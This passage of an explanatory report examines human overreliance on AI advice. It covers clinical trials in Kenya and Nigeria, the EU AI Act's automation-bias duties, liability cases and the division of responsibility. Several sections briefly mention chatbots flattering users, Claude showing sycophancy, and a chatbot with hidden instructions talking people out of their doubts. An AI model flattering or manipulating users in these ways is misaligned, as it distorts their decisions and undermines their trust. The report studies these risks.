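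Experts in that trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 mostly or definitely appropriate and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified. Since most of the advice was good, underreliance seems to have been the larger problem. The 42 bad alerts are too few to measure overreliance well, because an acceptance rate based on them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

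*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a treatment plan, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. This is close to a two-stage test with real patients. To protect the patients, a doctor then examined each one independently and treated them without using the AI's advice.

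The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they chose the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than chance. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, but the prescriptions did not clearly improve. The workers found the feedback helpful. Academic doctors who read the plans preferred the revised ones, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

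This disagreement is a reason for caution about the results from Penda, where reviewers also judged written records. AI can make a record more complete and consistent without improving the treatment. A trial of overreliance should therefore check decisions against something outside the record, such as a laboratory test, a planted error or an independent examination.

Abaluck and colleagues also tested whether poor input explained the poor advice. They gave the model the doctor's record of the symptoms instead of the health worker's. The advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Changing the input while keeping the model fixed can show whether a better form for entering symptoms would be worth building.

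In software development, automatic tests could find some of the errors that users accept, which would make a four-group trial cheaper. The experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues can't separate the effect of the model from that of the interface, because the developers who took part chose their own AI tools.

### Who can run such a trial?

Outside researchers usually can't run a four-group trial on a commercial chatbot without the company's cooperation, because only the company can assign its users to different versions, keep an old model running and connect each answer with what the user did next. Mitchell and colleagues note that private companies own most of the records of long-term use. Some users donate their conversations to research, but they weren't randomly assigned to groups, so researchers can't use those conversations to determine what caused a change.

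Researchers can instead build their own product. Bastani and colleagues built a website that sent students' messages to GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, which let them control the interface and the instructions given to the model. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* describes a similar approach in Chile, where a researcher created an AI assistant for a university econometrics course. If researchers use a model with downloadable weights, they can also keep the version fixed for as long as they like, or train two copies that differ in only one respect. But students who use a course assistant for a few weeks may not behave like people who have used ChatGPT every day for years.

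A company can cooperate with a trial without controlling the results. In the later Penda trial, OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Agweyu and colleagues published the full instructions given to the model. Other researchers can ask Penda for a test copy of the system, which costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to run. They could use it to check how often the model gives bad advice, but they would still need a clinic willing to take part to learn how often clinicians accept that advice.

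## Who should be responsible for protecting users from misplaced trust in AI?

When a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from an AI system, the developer, the deployer, the hospital or the doctor could have prevented the error. The law already places duties on some of these parties, but not always on the one that controls the cause of the error.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mentions overreliance, which it calls "automation bias". In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

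A company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually called a deployer, but the Act calls it a provider. In the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses the finished system in its work.

| Party | Term in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Company that trains a general-purpose model | Provider of the model |
| Company that builds a system on a model and markets it under its own name | Provider of the system |
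| Hospital, bank or other organisation that uses the system | Deployer |
| Person who uses a chatbot privately | None |

The last row follows from the definition of a deployer. That definition, as quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes anyone who uses AI in "a personal non-professional activity".

The EU AI Act's rules on overreliance apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's site, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the Act adds friction by requiring two competent people to each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some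 police and border work.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing it.

These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready, and the EU postponed them in July, as the law firm Cooley explains.

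| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Providers and organisations that use AI | February 2025, reworded July 2026 |
| Avoid manipulative techniques that cause significant harm | Providers and organisations that use AI | February 2025 |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | Providers | August 2026 |
| Design high-risk systems for human oversight | Providers | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
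| Assign competent, supported overseers | Organisations that use high-risk AI | The same dates |

A company that lawfully sells a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, provided it doesn't change the design significantly. This could discourage companies from improving old systems, although a small addition such as a source panel might not count as a significant change.

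Most everyday chatbot use falls outside the oversight rules. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The man who replaced salt with sodium bromide was using a general chatbot for a private purpose. He already knew that he was talking to an AI, which is what the Act would have entitled him to know if he had lived in the EU in late 2026.

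The ban on manipulation covers all AI systems, but probably not ordinary flattery. It applies only to systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" (Osborne Clarke, 2026, with the July amendments marked). A developer who trains a model on users' approval may produce flattery without intending to. The case might be stronger against a company that knew its model was distorting people's decisions and left it unchanged, but someone would still have to show significant harm.

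The duty to teach people about AI covers a company's staff and others who operate the system on its behalf, but not its customers. The July amendments made clear that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Why the automation bias rule is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the AI Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Research attributes automation bias partly to the design of the interface, which the provider controls. But tiredness, workload, training and colleagues' attitudes also contribute, and the provider can do little about those. Only Article 14, which covers providers, mentions the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think that the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should include awareness of it, so that the organisation using the system would share the duty. That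 reading is plausible but not explicit in the text.

The word "aware" is another weakness. A provider could add a notice telling staff that people tend to trust AI too much and consider the duty fulfilled, even though staff might soon stop reading it. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work.

A claimant would have trouble proving in court that automation bias had occurred. A single accepted error could have many causes, so the court would need evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-creating the conditions in an experiment would be too expensive, and they expect courts to depend on experts who study the records. If an overseer approved 200 loan decisions in ten minutes, for example, the time stamps alone would show that the overseer spent an average of three seconds on each.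 A reliance drill could provide better evidence.

In many cases nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of software that selects job applicants. Its provider considers a selection fair if each group's success rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the software picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test. A human overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's formula. If the overseer approved the list, an outsider couldn't easily tell whether they had relied on the software too much or had a good reason.

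The Act also mentions overreliance but not underreliance. A provider that fears a fine has an incentive to make overseers doubt everything, while rejecting good advice harms the organisation using the system and the people its decisions affect. At Penda Health, where experts judged most of the AI's alerts appropriate and clinicians often ignored them, a rule like this could have made care worse. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI in general, rather than to a single bias. The July amendments did not change the wording of the automation bias rule, so the standards are the most likely place to correct this.

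Providers can also avoid the rule by deciding for themselves that their system isn't high-risk, which the Act allows for some systems that only support a human decision. Yet a system that gives advice is the kind that people can overrely on. The EU considered dropping the requirement to register these systems in a public database, but kept a simplified version.

### Who pays after something goes wrong

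Product liability law applies after someone has suffered harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. Both the company that made the product and the maker of a faulty component can be liable, which could include the company that deploys an AI model and the one that developed it. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

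This law may protect chatbot users less than it appears to. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who only loses money on bad investment advice would get no compensation under it. Its introductory text also states that information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether a false sentence about bromide is a defect in the software or just false information, like an error in an e-book.

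American courts have placed the responsibility on professionals who use AI. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six invented cases. Ibrahim and colleagues use this example to illustrate overreliance. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers had also stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. OpenAI, whose chatbot had generated the fake cases, was not a party to the lawsuit.

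Companies that deploy AI have also had to pay for misleading users. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline pointed out that the correct rule was on another page of its site, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Such cases punish a company for encouraging unwarranted trust in its product, though a company that makes no claims about accuracy would face less risk of penalty.

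### What developers ask of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should treat users. These documents place a voluntary burden on the developer.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about, and should strengthen people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Users can ask it to argue for a particular view, but it shouldn't adopt a view just because it thinks they want to hear it. An update two months earlier clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their limits, according to OpenAI's *Model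 Release Notes* (2026).

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should acknowledge uncertainty and not sound more or less confident than it is. It should also avoid flattery and encourage independent thinking over reliance on itself. But the constitution allows reliance that a person would approve of on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account.

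Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as an attempt to give the model good character. For users, this difference matters less than whether the models behave as described. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic has found sycophancy in some of Claude's real conversations. Users can't demand compensation when a flattering answer conflicts with one of these documents. Still, outsiders can test the models against the documents, which also make it harder for a developer to argue that protecting users' judgment is somebody else's job.

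### The case for the developer, and the case for the deployer

Training affects more products than any other remedy. If a developer trains a model to abstain when it is unsure, every product built on the model gives fewer wrong answers, including products whose makers have never thought about overreliance. Developers are best placed to do this because a deployer can instruct a model to express uncertainty but can't easily fix poor calibration.

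When a developer changes a model, the change reaches every product built on it, even though those products may need different behavior. A model that abstains unless it is 95% sure might suit a pharmacy but irritate people playing a quiz. The developer usually doesn't know whether the person reading the answer is a nurse, a student or a novelist. Deployers can also undo good training. Naveed and Fain found that instructions alone can make a model much more sycophantic.

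The deployer knows what the product is for and can adapt it to the stakes. The maker of a school tutor can tell the model to give hints, as in the Turkish trial, and the maker of a medical tool can require a second look at unusual doses. A deployer can also make such changes within days and remove them if they don't work.

A deployer that builds on another company's model depends on what that company provides. The deployer may not know how the model was trained, and an update can suddenly change which mistakes the model makes. A small company also can't afford to have experts audit tens of thousands of answers. If the law made deployers alone responsible, developers would have less reason to fix faults that only they can fix. A more sensible rule would make the deployer responsible for how it uses the model, and the developer responsible for telling deployers how often the model is wrong,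 on what subjects, and when the model changes.

### Employers and the moral crumple zone

An employer decides how much work people have and how much time they get to check it. Suppose a doctor receives 50 AI-drafted letters a day and needs one minute to check each properly. If the hospital allows 20 minutes for this, the doctor can check 20 letters properly or spend 24 seconds on each of the 50. If two of the 50 letters are wrong, a doctor who picks 20 at random will check only 0.8 of the wrong ones on average. A good confidence indicator could help the doctor choose which letters to check, but the doctor would still be 30 minutes short of the time needed to check them all properly.

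The hospital would have time for full checking. If each AI draft saves three minutes of writing, the tool saves 150 minutes a day, and checking every draft fully would take 50 of those minutes. An employer that counts all 150 minutes as savings has in effect decided that nobody will check the drafts. If checking a draft took longer than writing it, the hospital would do better without the tool.

When an unchecked letter harms a patient, the doctor who signed it is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air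 France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the machines that had confused them.

Laws that require human oversight could create more of these positions, because they guarantee there is always a person to blame. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the researcher Johannes Walter says that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI. Another IAPP article reports that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned an overseer. A chart doesn't show whether the overseer has enough time to do the job. The Act requires that overseers have "support" and "authority", which could protect them if regulators interpret those words to include enough time and the right to say no without being punished for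 delay.

Not everyone who accepts an AI's error is in a moral crumple zone. The New York lawyers had access to legal databases, and the court gave them a chance to correct themselves, so they had the control that Elish's operators lacked. One can tell the two situations apart by asking whether the person had the time, information and authority to reject the output.

Employers have a defence as well. A clinic that buys an AI tool can't look inside the model, and may have no evidence of its accuracy beyond the seller's claims. Making the employer responsible also doesn't protect people who use chatbots at home.

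### How much can users learn to protect themselves?

Adults may choose how much to rely on a tool, just as they may choose to follow a friend's advice without checking it. They also know things that no company does, such as what they need an answer for and what they would lose if it were wrong. If companies had to prevent every bad decision, they would probably refuse to answer many useful questions.

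This argument is most convincing when users understand the risk and can do something about it. Training might give them that ability. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani et al., 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, then practised judging answers, rewriting questions and deciding whether to continue a conversation.

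Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information and so tended to produce poor answers, but nobody told the pupils this. The researchers compared 76 pupils who had attended the workshop with 40 who hadn't.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
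|---|---|---|
| Used the suggested question when it was good | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used the suggested question when it was poor | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score, of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The change in follow-up questions is large. Multiplying the figures suggests that pupils without the workshop used a poor question and did not follow up in roughly 48% of cases, compared with 21% for those with the workshop. Trained pupils also gave more weight to the question's quality when judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct.

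The workshop had less effect on how well pupils told good questions from poor ones. Trained pupils rejected more of the poor questions. They also kept slightly fewer of the good ones, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between these two effects was not significant, and neither was the improvement in a combined measure of how well pupils distinguished the two kinds (p = 0.15), so the workshop may have partly made pupils more cautious in general. This caution did little harm, because trained pupils who replaced a good question wrote one that worked about as well. When pupils without the workshop replaced a good question, they scored about 4 points out of 20 lower on those problems than when they kept it.

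Clerc and colleagues could not assign pupils at random. Whole classes went to one group or the other depending on their timetables, so the classes may have differed in science ability. The researchers also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who didn't finish. They did not test whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

For the question of responsibility, the workshop's biggest limitation is that it did not teach pupils to check facts against other sources, notice flattery or decide when not to use AI. Pupils can see that a question was poor when the answer doesn't fit the task, but a confident false statement may fit perfectly. Asking the chatbot a follow-up question may not expose the false statement either. A chatbot with hidden instructions to mislead people talked them out of their doubts. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and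 Aru, whose title states that a short AI literacy lesson "does not reduce over-reliance" on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT.

The workshop and its final scores suggest that education is worthwhile but not enough by itself. Even with training and a chatbot, pupils averaged only 11.4 points out of 20. Questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and their awareness of their own thinking did not predict how well they did, so a school or an employer can't identify who needs protection by asking people how careful they are.

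### Is it paternalistic to slow people down?

If users can't fully protect themselves, companies can do it for them, but some people will object that this treats adults like children. Someone who wants a quick answer and accepts the risk still has to wait 30 seconds. An expert has to answer the same reflective questions as a beginner. The company also decides whose decisions to slow down, which gives it influence over millions of people who never asked for its guidance.

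OpenAI's new Model Spec acknowledges this objection, warning in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that a model which decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz likewise says the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

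The objection applies to some remedies much more than others. A delay slightly restricts users' freedom, but an accurate confidence level gives them information without limiting their choices. Training a model not to flatter doesn't restrict users either, unless one thinks they have a right to unprompted agreement. It arguably gives them more control over their decisions, because flattery influences people without their noticing. Similarly, someone who accepts a false answer because it sounded certain has not knowingly taken a risk.

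Paternalism means protecting people from themselves, but many AI errors harm someone other than the user. A hospital that makes a doctor confirm an unusual dose is protecting the patient. The extra step may annoy the doctor, and it may be a bad idea if it causes alarm fatigue, but the doctor's freedom to take risks is not a good argument against it.

The most difficult case is friction that protects a competent adult from harm only to themselves. Letting people turn it off respects their choice, but those who overrely most may be the first to do so. One compromise is to match the friction to how serious and how reversible the harm would be. A film recommendation needs none. For a question about replacing salt, the product could show a plain warning and let the user continue. It would reserve a delay or an extra question for a few decisions that people can't undo, such as taking an unfamiliar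 drug.

Companies that protect users may lose customers, since people in experiments often preferred the model that flattered them. But people usually choose a chatbot without finding out which of its answers were wrong, so their choice is better evidence of how the answers felt than of whether they want protection from errors. If every developer would reduce flattery provided its competitors did too, a common rule would help them all. The rule would have to be fairly general, because a regulator can't specify how much agreement is appropriate in a conversation about a divorce.

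### Who can prevent the error, who can see it, and who profits?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The effort needed to prevent AI errors can vary. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a user can check any answer in two minutes.

- If users check everything, they spend 2,000 minutes to find 50 errors, or 40 minutes per error.
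- If the model improves and only 10 answers are wrong, they spend 200 minutes per error.
- If the deployer can flag 100 answers that include 30 of the original 50 errors, users who check only those spend under 7 minutes per error.
- If a developer spends $2 million on training that prevents one accepted error in every 10,000 conversations, on a service with 100 million conversations a day, each error prevented in the first year costs about 55 cents.

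The last figure depends entirely on the size of the service. For a product with 10,000 conversations a day, the same training would cost about $5,500 per error in the first year. So it makes sense for large developers to pay for improvements to the model and for small deployers to concentrate on a few dangerous situations.

Responsibility should depend on knowledge and profit as well as cost. A party can't prevent errors it never finds out about. A company that earns money when people trust its product has a reason to encourage that trust, and it can use some of the money to make the product trustworthy.

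| Party | What it can prevent cheaply | What it can see | How it profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Guessing, flattery and false confidence in every product | Patterns in tests and in its own products, but seldom the consequences | Fees that grow with use |
| Deployer | Errors in the tasks its product is built for | What users typed and clicked, but often not what they did next | Subscriptions, sales or lower costs |
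| Employer | Errors that people would catch if they had time | Complaints, corrections and results | Savings on labour |
| User | Errors about their own situation, and claims that are easy to look up | Their own circumstances, but often not the error | Saved time and effort |

No party does best on every criterion. Users are in the weakest position to see an error, since anyone who could see it wouldn't accept it. That is a strong argument against making users responsible by default, though it doesn't apply to someone who ignores a clear and specific warning. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, which suggests that liability would influence developers.

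### A developer's own chatbot

For ChatGPT and Claude, most of the responsibility should lie with the company that makes each product. That company trains the model, designs the interface, keeps the conversation logs and receives the subscription fees, so it can't blame a supplier. It can also run the kind of four-group trial that outsiders can't. The case is stronger for private users, who have no employer to give them time or training.

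The EU has simplified supervision of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. According to Cooley, the EU's AI Office will have sole authority over these systems, except in areas such as policing and finance, where national authorities keep their role. But most general chatbots are not high-risk under the AI Act, so the AI Office can't enforce the rule on automation bias against them. The main remaining pressures on companies to protect users are liability, consumer protection law and the companies' own promises.

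Users keep some responsibility for what they tell the chatbot and what they do after a warning. If ChatGPT had told the man that bromide is poisonous to eat and he had eaten it anyway, few people would blame OpenAI. According to Illingworth, the man had read only that bromide can replace chloride.

### A hospital tool built on another company's model

A hospital might buy a diagnostic assistant from a company that built it on another developer's general model. The developer, the toolmaker, the hospital and the doctor using the tool can then each blame the others for misplaced trust. The fairest way to divide responsibility is by what each one controls. The developer should report how well calibrated the model is and give notice before changing it. The toolmaker should test the tool on medical cases, show the evidence for each suggestion and make serious doubts hard to miss. The hospital should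 provide time and training, and run drills where it can do so safely. The doctor is responsible for using professional judgment within those conditions.

EU law will partly enforce this division. If the assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, the toolmaker will, from August 2028, have to design it so that doctors can oversee it, and the hospital will have to support those doctors. These rules may not cover software that is only a convenience and endangers nobody if it fails. They put the least pressure on the developer of the general model. The toolmaker could fill that gap by requiring access to test results and a fixed model version in its contract with the developer.

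When several parties share a duty, each can easily leave it to the others. A harmed patient shouldn't have to work out whether the cause was calibration, interface design or a tired doctor. The Product Liability Directive addresses this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies can then divide the cost among themselves. It doesn't cover the hospital's staffing decisions, so a patient harmed by those would need a separate claim for negligence.

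An organisation that controls several of the causes of misplaced trust can fix more of them. Penda Health, for example, could both adjust the alerts in its tool and coach the clinicians who saw them. A hospital that buys a finished product can't change the alerts, so it should at least have a way to tell the toolmaker which ones its doctors ignore.

### A downloadable model

When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it gives up most of its control. It can't update the copies, see how people use them or add a warning later. Someone else can retrain the model to flatter users more or never abstain from answering. The developer may also earn nothing from a particular use.

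A model's developer makes the decisions that every copy inherits. If the model guesses when it should abstain, the developer could have found that out before release. So the developer should be responsible for the model's condition at release and for publishing honest test results, including how often the model guesses. It would be unreasonable to hold the developer responsible for a version that others had retrained.

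A company that builds a product on the model takes on the remaining responsibility. The AI Act treats it as a provider whether or not it trained the model. The Product Liability Directive exempts free, open-source software that people supply outside a business, but a manufacturer that puts such software, including a free model, into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately at home has no deployer or employer, and in practice takes on both roles. The argument that adults may choose their own risks is strongest here, because this person has usually picked the model deliberately and can change its instructions. The option of running a model at home also limits what any rule for commercial chatbots can achieve. If rules made those chatbots too slow or discouraging, some people would switch to a downloaded model with no friction,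 and those most attached to quick, agreeable answers would have the most reason to switch.
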